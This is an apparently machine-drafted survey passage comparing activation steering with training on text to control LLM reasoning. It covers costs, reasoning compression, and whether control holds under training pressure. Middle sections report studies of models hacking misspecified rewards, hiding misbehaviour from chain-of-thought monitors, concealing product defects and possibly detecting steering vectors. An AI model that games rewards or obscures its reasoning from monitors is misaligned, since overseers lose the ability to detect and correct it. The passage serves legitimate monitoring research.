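A steering vector takes almost no storage and almost no arithmetic to apply. But someone has to find the vector first, which can take from minutes to a full reinforcement learning run, and then run the model in software that can add the vector to its activations. Training on text takes more computing time before the model's first use, but afterwards the model runs at its normal speed. Each approach has shortened the maths reasoning of the same 7-billion-parameter model by about 60%. On rough assumptions, steering takes less total computing time until the model has answered tens of millions of questions.

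### Parameters, memory and operations

Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. Using one vector per layer therefore takes a total of 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or about 0.0016% of the number of weights.

*DATE-LM* (2025) uses a common rule for counting operations. For a model with N weights, processing a token takes about 2N operations (a multiplication and an addition per weight), and training on one takes about 6N. For this model, processing a token takes about 16 billion operations. Adding the vectors takes another 131,072, less than 0.001% as many.

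Training with frozen weights takes about 4N operations per token, the count that *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) uses for LoRA. The error signal must still pass back through the frozen layers to reach the vectors or adapters, but training doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights.

The table assumes 16-bit storage and a LoRA on every attention and feed-forward matrix. One GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte.

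| | One vector per layer | LoRA, rank 4 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained numbers | 131,072 | 10.5 million | 8 billion |
| Storage for each version | 0.25 MiB | 20 MiB | 15 GiB |
| Memory for weights and optimiser | 15 GiB | 15 GiB | 120 GiB |
| Operations to train on a token | 32 billion | 32 billion | 48 billion |
| Extra operations to generate a token | 131,072 | 21 million, or none if merged | None |

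The vectors for 100 variants of the model take up 25 MiB in total, while 100 fully tuned copies take up about 1.5 TiB.

The 120 GiB follows the breakdown in *PocketRL* (Chung and Du, 2026) for reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model. The program normally keeps one 16-bit copy of the weights for generating text, another for training and a 32-bit copy that preserves small updates. The usual optimiser, Adam, also stores two running averages for every weight. The three copies and the averages together take 113 GiB. With vectors or LoRA, one frozen copy can serve for both generation and training, and the optimiser needs very little memory. The actual saving is smaller because training also stores activations. In *SRPO* (2026), a rank-128 LoRA used about a third of the memory of full fine-tuning and reached 97.8% of its accuracy on AIME 2024.

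Chung and Du's own method narrows this gap by compressing the gradients and using a single 16-bit copy of the weights, with an extra half byte per weight to track rounding errors. It still trains every weight but reduces the total memory from 113 GiB to 18 GiB, about 4 GiB more than the frozen weights alone would take.

### Training a vector by reinforcement learning

Sinii and colleagues trained vectors that come close to full tuning in accuracy, and they describe the vectors as needing drastically less computing and storage. They are right about storage but overstate the savings in computing, because the vectors, LoRA and full tuning all went through the same training loop, in which the model generates several solutions to every problem.

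Generating a rollout token takes 2N operations with either method. Full tuning then takes another 6N, for a total of 8N, while training only the vectors takes another 4N, for a total of 6N, which is a quarter less. The percentage of time saved is probably smaller, because the model must generate tokens one at a time but can train on them in parallel.

LoRA's saving would disappear if it needed a third more training steps than full fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning* gives some evidence that this could happen. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, LoRA needed 56% more steps than full fine-tuning at rank 8 and 13% more at rank 64, though each setup was run only once. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) estimates that LoRA takes a third of the computation of full fine-tuning, but its formula omits backpropagation through the frozen layers.

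A difference of means avoids all this because it needs only forward passes over existing text. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) processed the contrasting examples for seven tasks in about 15 minutes on one H100, a data-centre GPU. This took no more memory than the model needs to generate text.

### The slowdown during use

Steering slows a model more than the operation count suggests. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, measured the slowdown in a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They added vectors of zeros at all 28 layers, so the text stayed the same. Steering reduced the number of tokens produced per second by 6.5% on long outputs and 12.3% on short ones when the GPU processed many requests together, and by 16% and 21% when it processed one request at a time.

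The additions make up only about 0.001% of this model's arithmetic. Most of the delay probably comes from interrupting the normal computation after every layer, which should matter less in larger models. Feng and colleagues steered a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with three methods and found slowdowns of 3% to 12% for single requests.

The choice of software can matter much more. EasySteer runs inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. On long outputs, it was 10.8 and 22.3 times as fast as two older steering tools built on the Transformers library. Most of that difference probably comes from vLLM itself, but a developer who has to give up vLLM to steer a model still loses that speed.

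More elaborate steering can also slow generation more. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps. Passing activations through a sparse autoencoder added 5% to 51% to generation time, while a plain vector added at most 3%. Using one autoencoder feature as a fixed vector avoids the autoencoder's overhead because the autoencoder does not have to run during generation.

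Developers can sometimes eliminate the extra computation per token. They can merge a LoRA into the weights. An unmerged LoRA adds operations to every use, according to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026). They can also store a fixed vector as a bias in the model, if the serving software supports one there. *CASAL* trains weights to reproduce steered activations, using an estimated 1% of the computation needed for full fine-tuning.

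### Steering towards shorter reasoning

Fewer tokens can easily make up for a slowdown of a few percent. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, train one vector on 100 pairs of solutions, each with a wordy version and a concise one. Training favours the concise version, using a score that corrects for length. It also limits how far the vector may shift the model's next-token probabilities, which keeps the steering from becoming too strong. The researchers measure the shift by the KL divergence from the normal probabilities p to the steered ones q:

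KL = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

In models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the vector cut the number of tokens by up to 69.4% on five maths and coding tests while maintaining accuracy. On MATH-500, an 8-billion-parameter model ran 2.7 times as fast with it.

An earlier version by Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), also called *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, used a difference of means instead. The model wrote 50 ordinary solutions and GPT-4o wrote concise ones, mostly in mathematical notation. The vector was the average difference between the activations at the last token of each. The researchers then calculated the strength s from a limit ε on the KL divergence. Leaving out a correction for curvature, the formula is

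s = 2√ε / a

where a is how far the whole list of next-token scores moves per unit of strength. With their limit of 0.001 and an a of 0.2, s would be about 0.32. The limit applies to each step separately, so small shifts can still add up over a long solution.

The table compares this vector with a prompt that asks for at most five words per step.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, steered | Tokens, normal | Tokens, prompted | Tokens, steered |
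|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | MATH-500 | 88.8% | 89.0% | 3,984 | 1,852 | 1,543 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | GSM8K | 88.6% | 88.6% | 1,080 | 550 | 536 |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | MATH-500 | 89.2% | 89.2% | 3,554 | 3,028 | 2,353 |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | GSM8K | 89.1% | 89.3% | 2,610 | 914 | 850 |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 4,508 | 3,400 | 2,222 |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 96.5% | 96.4% | 1,530 | 1,116 | 830 |

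Prompting gets most of the saving in the Qwen model without a vector, and accuracy stays within a point of normal. It works much less well for the other two models on MATH-500.

The researchers drew the 50 examples from the same datasets they tested on, which could have inflated the results. However, a vector made from GSM8K problems worked nearly as well on MATH-500, so the choice of examples probably had little effect. The 2025 version also reports a 2.73-fold speed-up for the Llama model on MATH-500, which is harder to explain because cutting its output from 3,554 to 2,353 tokens should make it only about 1.5 times as fast.

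### The same saving from a length reward

*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained the same distilled Qwen model with a simple length penalty: any response over 4,000 tokens gets no reward. On MATH problems, the model's responses shrank from 3,999 to 1,634 tokens, a 59% cut, compared with 61% for steering. Across five maths tests, the average cut was 69%, and accuracy rose slightly on every test.

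Training took 450 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of 3.7 million rollouts and up to 14.7 billion tokens, compared with 50 pairs of solutions for the steering vector. The model also generated many rollouts it learned nothing from. Early in training, about half the problems had no rewarded rollouts, mostly because every response was too long, so Liu and colleagues discarded those problems and sampled more.

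Long rollouts make training take a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues' penalty limits this because the program can stop every rollout at 4,000 tokens, whereas penalties without a hard cut-off need full-length rollouts. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) halved the output of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a length penalty that was stronger on easier problems. Its training allowed rollouts of about 16,000 tokens, roughly four times Liu and colleagues' limit.

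The extra resources may improve results on hard problems. Liu and colleagues' model used 76% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 with no loss of accuracy. Azizi and colleagues report no results on AIME, and Vitenko's steering did more damage on harder problems.

### Preparation and upkeep

Steering needs contrasting examples, which can be expensive if a person has to label them. Feng and colleagues used up to 1,000 pairs per task, although 300 to 500 worked about as well. They made most of the pairs automatically by matching each question with a right and a wrong answer. Making pairs automatically is harder for a target such as careful checking, which has no answer key.

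Developers next search for a layer and a strength. Trying five strengths at each of 32 layers means testing 160 settings. With 100 problems per setting and 1,600 tokens per answer, the search takes 25.6 million tokens. This takes little compute for one behaviour, but Feng and colleagues found that the best settings differ between tasks, so developers have to repeat the search for each task. They may also have to repeat it for each new model, although some of Sinii and colleagues' vectors worked in models closely related to the original.

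Some ways of finding a vector take much more computation. *FineSteer* (2026) reports that BiPO, which trains a vector on preferences between answers, takes far more computation than the other steering methods in its comparison. A sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, the size that Fang and colleagues used, has about 537 million weights for a single layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Feng and colleagues point out that ready-made autoencoders exist for only a few model families.

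Token methods need suitable data and a grader. Checking a maths answer takes almost no compute, but having another model of the same size read every rollout raises the total from 8N to 10N operations per token. Weak data can also damage a strong model. When Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on public problems, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They recovered the lost accuracy by keeping only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaling them down and adding them to the original model. Switching to a new base model usually means repeating the training.

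### Who can use each method

Anyone who can send a prompt can ask for shorter reasoning. Many companies also let customers fine-tune their closed models by uploading example text, without handling the weights. Some also accept a grader for reinforcement learning.

Steering needs access to the activations while the model runs. Only the company that runs a closed model can add the vector, unless it offers steering to customers. Azizi and colleagues' 2025 version nevertheless describes their method as equally applicable to open and closed models. Anyone with suitable hardware can steer an open model, but they have to run it and maintain the software themselves.

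### The break-even point

Suppose the distilled Qwen model normally writes 4,000 tokens per answer and generating a million tokens costs $0.20. Prompting shortens the answer to 1,850 tokens, and both steering and a length reward shorten it to 1,600. Steering costs $10 in computing to set up and generates 6.5% fewer tokens per second, so each token costs about 7% more.

Chung and Du's tests allow an estimate of the training cost. They priced 12,800 rollouts for a model of this size at $1.40 with their own software and $12.45 with verl, which Liu and colleagues used. At those rates, 3.7 million rollouts would cost about $400 with Chung and Du's software and $3,600 with verl. Both figures are probably low, because Liu and colleagues allowed longer rollouts and discarded some.

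| Answers | No control | Prompt | Steering | Length reward, $400 training | Length reward, $3,600 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $8 | $4 | $13 | $403 | $3,603 |
| 1 million | $800 | $370 | $352 | $720 | $3,920 |
| 10 million | $8,000 | $3,700 | $3,430 | $3,600 | $6,800 |
| 100 million | $80,000 | $37,000 | $34,250 | $32,400 | $35,600 |
| 1 billion | $800,000 | $370,000 | $342,000 | $320,000 | $324,000 |

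Steering becomes cheaper than no control after about 22,000 answers, and cheaper than the prompt after about 360,000. Training becomes cheaper than steering after about 17 million answers if it costs $400, or 160 million if it costs $3,600. Halving the slowdown from steering would double both of these thresholds, and storing the vector in the model as a bias could mean that training never becomes cheaper. The table also leaves out wages. A week of an engineer's time could easily cost more than the cheaper training run, so the best choice for a small team may be whichever method its software already supports.

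## Does the control hold under pressure to get around it?

The training signal can put pressure on a control method, because it may reward a model as much for hiding an unwanted behaviour (obfuscation) as for giving it up.

Consistency training on text can cause obfuscation, and a badly designed reward can make a model's reasoning look compliant when its output is not. Newer training methods reduce both problems, though it is unclear whether the improvement would persist under further training. Steering a model whose weights are fixed creates no training pressure to evade control. The model might still detect the steering vector and counteract it, but the evidence for detection is mixed.

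### Rare or silent

Suppose a model follows users' wrong suggestions in 40% of rollouts, and its reasoning shows this in 80% of those. A monitor that reads the reasoning flags 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of rollouts. After the model undergoes some training, the monitor flags only 4%. The model may be following wrong suggestions less often, or its reasoning may show it less often when it does.

| | Behaviour occurs | Shows when it occurs | Flagged | Missed |
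|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 80% | 32% | 8% |
| Behaviour becomes rare | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% |
| Behaviour becomes silent | 40% | 10% | 4% | 36% |

The monitor flags the same share in both cases, so rewarding fewer flags favors neither. The outcome depends on which change is easier to reach through training.

To tell them apart, researchers need a second measure of the behaviour, one not used in training. For suggestions, they can compare the model's answers with and without the suggestion. For code, they can run tests that the model has not seen.

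### Consistency training can silence the cue

BCT, the text version of consistency training, trains the model on a response it wrote without seeing the cue. That response never mentions the cue, so training on it discourages the model from mentioning the cue as well as from following it.

In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models stop mentioning a cue but are still influenced by it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on multiple-choice questions that came with someone else's argument for a wrong answer. They then tested the models on much harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, using this cue and five others. One of the five is a black square that marks the correct option in every example but a wrong option in the real question.

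For each question, the researchers sampled one response with the cue and one without. When the answer switched to the suggested option, they checked whether the response mentioned the cue.

BCT made such mentions much rarer in both models, for the trained cue and on average for the five new ones. A control run applied the same training to two copies of the clean prompt. Mentions stayed close to their original level, so the drop came from the consistency target, not from fine-tuning in general.

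### Matching rates instead of responses

Imran and colleagues propose a method that leaves the wording of the response alone. Rate matching samples many responses with and without the cue and compares how often the model picks the suggested answer. Let p be that rate with the cue and p₀ the rate without it. T(i) is 1 if response i picks the suggested answer and 0 if it does not. Each response to the prompt with the cue gets the reward

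r(i) = −(p − p₀) × (T(i) − p)

Suppose the model picks the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue (p = 0.4) and 5% of the time without it (p₀ = 0.05). A response that picks it gets a reward of −0.35 × (1 − 0.4) = −0.21, and any other response gets −0.35 × (0 − 0.4) = +0.14. If p falls below p₀, the signs reverse, so training moves p toward p₀ rather than toward zero. The reward doesn't depend on whether the response mentions the cue.

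BCT reduced switches more than rate matching did on the cue used in training. On the new cues, the two methods did equally well in Llama, but only rate matching helped GPT-OSS on average. BCT made GPT-OSS much more likely to defend a wrong answer the researchers had planted in an earlier turn of the conversation.

Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of any new cue in either model. In GPT-OSS, it reduced mentions of the trained cue but increased mentions of new cues on average.

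That exception shows the limit of the method. If nearly all the responses that mention a cue also follow it, penalising the model for following the cue also discourages it from mentioning the cue. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways training on outputs alone can have this effect. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalise to safe-looking reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe output more likely, in which case the reward reinforces both.

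Some of the switches in this experiment were probably chance. The models got less than a fifth of the questions right even without a cue, so they must often have been guessing. A model that guesses evenly among five options will switch to the suggested one in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of pairs, without any influence from the cue to report. If training removes real influence, these chance switches become a larger share of the remaining switches, and the models could mention the cue less often without any obfuscation.

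Two results suggest that this is not the main explanation. Guessing should move answers away from the suggested option as often as towards it, but answers moved away much less often. In Llama, rate matching reduced switches on the new cues as much as BCT did, without a significant drop in mentions.

The measured rates of mention are probably higher than a real monitor's detection rate would be. Imran and colleagues counted any text that would make no sense without the cue, including indirect references that a reader who didn't know about the cue might miss.

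Rate matching needs few questions but many rollouts per question. Imran and colleagues used 64 questions with 256 rollouts each, half with the cue and half without, or 16,384 rollouts in total. BCT used 4,096 responses, half of them ordinary instruction-following examples. In preliminary tests, it needed at least 2,000 questions to have a significant effect.

Developers can also use rate matching without a clean prompt. For example, a user's political views may show in every sentence of a message, leaving no cue to delete. A developer could then write several versions of the message and train the model towards its average rate across them.

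Imran and colleagues argue that ACT, the activation version of consistency training, should cause obfuscation too, because its target activations also come from a prompt without the cue. They did not test this. If the activations matched their targets perfectly, the cue could no longer influence the answer through the matched tokens, and there would be less to hide. A partial match, however, might remove whatever leads the model to mention the cue but leave some of what moves its answer. Irpan and colleagues' results with ACT showed that partial matches are normal in practice.

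### A wrong reward is enough

Reasoning can also be uninformative when nothing in training discourages openness. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied what happens when the reward favours the wrong thing, for example because a grader has a bug.

The experiment used pairs of models and three tasks. Both models in each pair were trained from the same starting point on the same prompts, but one received a reward that matched the instructions and the other received a reward that contradicted them.

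- The model has to keep its response within a word limit, but the wrong reward goes to responses that exceed it.
- The model has to judge two answers that people liked equally, but the wrong reward favours a strong preference for the one by Google's Gemini over the one by Claude.
- The model has to write code that passes all ten tests, but the wrong reward goes to code that passes some and fails others.

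These tasks are artificial, but a program can detect with certainty when the model has hacked the reward. With the wrong reward, three open models hacked in 87% of rollouts on average, compared with 5% for the models with the right reward. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the instructions and chain of thought but not the output. It flagged only 18% of the hacking rollouts.

On the first task, the models mostly reasoned about staying within the word limit, then wrote up to three times the limit. On the coding task, the reasoning in some runs shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Replacing an older monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, with GPT-5.6 Luna helped when the reasoning contained draft code to check. It did not help on the judging task, where the models rarely discussed their bias.

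Yan and Hewitt attribute this to models reasoning mainly about what is in the prompt, which asks for a short response. An outcome reward also reinforces a plan to be brief if a long response follows it. Given these explanations, calling this deception would be a stretch. The contradiction is not essential, because when the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, the monitor did slightly worse on average, although it did better for one of the three models.

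The uninformative reasoning still affected the output. Yan and Hewitt gave the reasoning from the word-limit task to the original models, which had never received the wrong reward. With this reasoning, the models exceeded the limit between 85% and 93% of the time, although the researchers had chosen a limit that only about a tenth of a model's ordinary responses would exceed. Much of the reasoning listed many topics to cover, which leads to a long response, but did not state any intention to write one. So a monitor can learn little about a model's aim from a chain of thought that still affects the output.

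### Describing the reward

Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to find out what the reward favours and teach the model to write about it. Nobody has to know in advance that the reward is wrong.

1. During the first training run, save the model's outputs and rewards on 50 separate questions every ten steps.
2. Show another language model the five questions with the most varied rewards, and have it write eight guesses at what the reward favours.
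3. Put each guess in the untrained model's prompt, and keep the one that raises its reward the most.
4. Train again from the start, adding this description to half the prompts when the model writes its rollouts. Leave the description out when updating the weights, so that the model learns to bring up the reward without being told about it.

Half the prompts omit the description. If they all included it, nearly every rollout would discuss the reward, whether its own reward was high or low, so training would not favour the discussion.

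The score in the table is the share of rollouts flagged in models with the wrong reward, multiplied by the share cleared in models with the right one.

| Task | Hacking, ordinary training | Hacking, with description | Score, ordinary training | Score, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 100% | 78% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judging | 98% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 62% | 60% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

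Averaged over the tasks, the monitor caught 85% of the hacking, up from 18%. One coding model wrote that it needed to produce a buggy solution. The models hacked nearly as often as before, so the method makes hacking easier to detect, but developers still have to fix the reward.

The score on the judging task stayed low because of false alarms. A model with the correct reward for this task learned to write that it should aim for a tie regardless of the quality of the answers. Its reward did favour this, but a monitor flagged the statement as cheating.

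A developer might be able to correct a wrong reward just by reading its description, without the second training run. The descriptions of wrong rewards were explicit about the problem, for example that the reward favoured Gemini's response regardless of quality. But descriptions of correct rewards could be alarming too. For one coding model with the right reward, the description included a warning that the grader might reject valid but unconventional solutions, although the grader only ran the tests.

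### Rewarding informative reasoning

Bakker and Anwar's objective is the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, which requires no labels, monitor or description of the reward. An earlier paper by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, used this quantity during ordinary reinforcement learning to keep reasoning from becoming less monitorable. Bakker and Anwar use it in a separate stage of training to repair models whose reasoning has already become less informative.

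The model writes n rollouts for a question q, each with a chain of thought C(i) and an output Y(i). The reward for rollout i is

r(i) = [log P(Y(i) | q, C(i)) − log(average over k of P(Y(i) | q, C(k)))] / length of Y(i)

The formula compares how likely the output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after the reasoning from all n rollouts. For example, with four rollouts and a one-token output, if the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the others, the average is 0.3 and the reward is log(0.8 / 0.3) ≈ 0.98. If the output is equally likely after all four, the reward is 0, because the reasoning doesn't help predict which output will follow.

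The researchers make the method safer in two ways. Within each group, they cap the rewards of the most informative quarter, so training concentrates on the reasoning that reveals least. They also limit how much the model can change the output it gives after a particular chain of thought. Without that limit, the model could earn the reward by inventing a private code, like the disguised Catalan numbers that Levy and colleagues imagine.

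Bakker and Anwar tested the method on two models that concealed misbehaviour. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that often wrote code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Earlier training had penalised the model when a monitor noticed this. The other was GPT-OSS-120B acting as a customer support agent. It had learned to deny product defects by training on documents that described such concealment and the monitoring of it. The last two columns of the table show the behaviour's frequency multiplied by the monitor's rates of catching and missing it.

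| Model | Misbehaviour | Caught when it occurs | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 1% | 85% |
| Coding, after | 26.6% | 37.4% | 10% | 17% |
| Customer support, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | 22% | 34% |
| Customer support, after | 24.5% | 93.1% | 23% | 2% |

These results are the reverse of obfuscation, but the number of flags is just as misleading. In the customer support model, denials fell by more than half and almost none went undetected by the monitor, yet the share of flagged rollouts barely changed. In the coding model, misbehaviour fell by about two thirds while the share of flagged hacks rose eightfold. A developer who tracked only flags would conclude that the coding model had become worse.

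The misbehaviour fell even though nothing in the reward favours correct code or honest answers. To find out why, Bakker and Anwar had the old coding model continue from the new model's reasoning, and the new model continue from the old model's. Most of the improvement came from the reasoning. The old model could already write correct code after a chain of thought that planned it, but it rarely wrote such a plan itself.

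Longer reasoning does not explain the result. When the researchers rewarded the coding model for length alone until its reasoning was about as long, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the hacks. Without the limit on changing outputs, the monitor caught more of the remaining hacks (54.5%), but it also wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other rollouts, compared with 3.9% with the limit. The model also solved less than half as many problems correctly.

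The method partly repairs reasoning that a length penalty has compressed. On GPQA, it recovered 56% of the monitorability that GPT-OSS-120B had lost and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME problems, which were not part of the training, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability and kept 73% of the savings.

Training on this signal also made it easier to predict from partly finished reasoning whether the response to a harmful request would be safe. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, prediction accuracy on three test sets rose by 5 to 11 points for a language model that read the text, and by 3 to 9 points for a probe on the activations. These figures weight safe and unsafe responses equally, so accuracy would not rise automatically just because the model became safer.

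A model could earn the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. Some copying did occur, but deleting the copied answers hardly affected the monitorability scores.

Bakker and Anwar leave open whether the gains would survive further training or a model that tries to avoid detection, particularly as models get better at the unwritten reasoning that Wang, Low and colleagues studied.

### Steering without training pressure

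Training a model against a probe that reads its activations can make the probe fail, just as training against a monitor that reads its text can make the monitor fail, because training can change what the probe detects without changing the behaviour it is meant to detect.

Adding a vector while a model generates text leaves the weights fixed, so the model does not learn from being steered. This protects against obfuscation learned through training, which requires updating the weights.

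The protection ends if someone trains the weights while the vector is active, because rewarding the behaviour that the vector suppresses would favour weights that counteract the vector. Even with fixed weights, steering isn't reliable, since a prompt can push the activations in the opposite direction.

### Do models notice a steering vector?

A model with fixed weights could still resist a vector within a single response if it could detect the change. Researchers study detection through concept injection, in which they add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that Claude models sometimes did, but unreliably, and that the results depended heavily on context.

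A model's written answer may understate what it detects. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during a conversation. The model later denied that anything had happened, but its internal signals suggested that it had detected the injections. When the prompt explained how a model might have access to its earlier activations, sensitivity to real injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points. The internal signals carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, about half the 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) needed to identify the concept perfectly.

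A simpler possible explanation is that a steering vector just makes "yes" more likely whatever the question. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) raises this possibility for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Latent Introspection* tested for it in Qwen with unrelated control questions. The answers to those questions shifted less, which suggests that a general bias towards "yes" is not the whole explanation for Qwen.

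In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make the more basic objection that a test can show introspection only if it requires information that is not available from the input and requires the model to represent its own internal state, beyond doing the task. They found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from manipulation of the input. The models may detect that something is unusual without detecting that someone has changed their activations.

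In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested several explanations that do not involve introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. The most promising candidates for introspection are the leading companies' own models, but outsiders cannot change those models' activations. He therefore thinks it is up to researchers at those companies to show that their models are different.

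Whether detection counts as introspection matters less for controlling a model. A model that detects only that something is unusual might still become more hesitant or infer that it might be in a test, which could distort an experiment that uses steering. To resist the steering vector, the model would also have to work out which way the vector pushes and compensate for it. Concept injection experiments measure what a model reports, so they don't show whether it compensates.

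A behaviour that persists under steering is weak evidence of resistance. Vitenko's model usually still expressed doubt when steered away from it, but the vector may have been too weak to overcome a strong tendency. Heyman and Vandeputte saw changes in later layers, but these don't look like resistance either, because they made a vector's effect more like that of a prompt asking for the same behaviour.

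Models are good at recovering from errors in their text, but a wrong sentence appears once and stays in the context, where the model can compare it with the question. A steering vector is usually still active while the model tries to correct itself, so it may affect the correction too. There would be better evidence that a model can resist steering if it began to follow the vector, then returned to its original reasoning while the vector was still active, and did so more often than chance variation in its responses would explain.

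## Can the two approaches be combined?

Steering and text-based control can be combined, and some of the methods described so far already do this. Sinii and colleagues, for example, trained steering vectors with a reward for correct written answers. Developers can also steer a model that has examples in its prompt, use steering to produce training text, change a model's activations while it trains on text, or use a probe to choose training text.

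One of the clearest benefits of combining the approaches comes from steering a model during training and removing the vector afterwards. In one experiment, a model trained this way learned new facts without becoming much more likely to make things up, and it kept far more of the facts than a model steered after training. The main danger is that a vector or probe for one trait can also affect other traits, and ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal this.

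### Steering and examples together

A model can pick up a behaviour from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose a formula for the combined effect of examples and steering. They treat the model as having a degree of belief in a concept, such as answering the way a narcissist would. Examples in the prompt are evidence for that concept. A steering vector changes the prior, the belief before any evidence, by the same factor whatever the prompt contains.

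In terms of the odds of showing the behaviour, the formula is

log odds = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the model's starting log odds, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The researchers fit b, a, γ and α to the model's answers. With α between 0 and 1, each new example counts for less than the one before.

Adding logarithms means multiplying odds. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 9 (a probability of 10%), and a set of examples and a steering vector each triple them. Either one alone raises the odds to 1 to 3, or 25%. Both together raise them to 1 to 1, or 50%. The vector therefore adds 15 percentage points without the examples and 25 with them.

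Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas, including a narcissist and a psychopath. The model read up to 128 answers written in character, then answered yes or no to whether it would say a given statement. The steering vectors were differences between mean activations. At steering strengths not used to fit the formula, the predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98.

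The risk is a sudden change in behaviour. The persona becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero, which happens at

N = ((−b − a × m) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

In the example above, b is log(1/9), or −2.2. If γ is 0.55 and α is 0.5, it takes (2.2 / 0.55)² = 16 examples to reach even odds. A vector that triples the odds adds 1.1, which leaves 1.1 to make up, and that takes (1.1 / 0.55)² = 4 examples. Adding the vector would make a fairly safe ten-example prompt unsafe.

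Steering equally hard in the opposite direction raises the number to 36. This helps against many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills the prompt with examples of the unwanted behaviour, but the attacker can still add more examples.

The formula has been tested only on fairly simple behaviour. It describes averages over many questions with short answers, and it no longer holds when steering is too strong. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. A long response is also harder to describe with one constant because the effect of an instruction varies greatly from token to token, as Heyman and Vandeputte found.

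### Steering a single token

A prompt comes before the response, while steering usually changes activations at every token. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked whether changing the activation of one existing token could have the same effect as adding a token to the prompt.

Their proof concerns a single attention head. The head gives each available token a weight and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' values, which are vectors computed from their activations. Suppose, with single numbers for values, that the last prompt token has a weight of 1 and a value of 2, and that the other tokens have a total weight of 3 and a value of 0. Adding a prompt token with a weight of 2 and a value of 5 gives

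(3 × 0 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 5) / (3 + 1 + 2) = 2

Steering can produce the same output without the extra token, by changing the last token's weight to 3 and its value to 4:

(3 × 0 + 3 × 4) / (3 + 3) = 2

Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, a vector exists that lets one steered token match the effect of a prompt, and that this vector keeps working for a range of later activations. Outside that range, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. Longer prompts are generally harder to match. The proof holds everything else in the model fixed, so it doesn't show that steering one token can replace a prompt in a whole model.

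In their experiments, Zhu and Zhu applied ordinary difference-of-means vectors to only one or five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. They call this prefix steering. They tested it on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five tasks: refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, and two formats for the final answer to a maths problem. Prefix steering often kept much of the control that came from steering every token, and it usually reduced accuracy less. In some cases, steering every token gave stronger control.

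The results for answer formats are the most relevant to reasoning. The steering ended before or near the start of the solution but still affected how the model wrote the final answer. Prompting worked well for boxed answers but less well for plain text, possibly because the models habitually box their maths answers. A steering vector may therefore be most useful alongside a prompt when the instruction goes against a model's habit, although Zhu and Zhu compared the two methods rather than combining them.

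Steering only the prompt's last token should also avoid most of the slowdown during generation. But steering at one token may not be enough for a task that needs different behaviour at different stages. The researchers also chose the layer and strength that gave the most control while allowing a loss of up to 20% of the original accuracy score.

### Training a model on its own steered text

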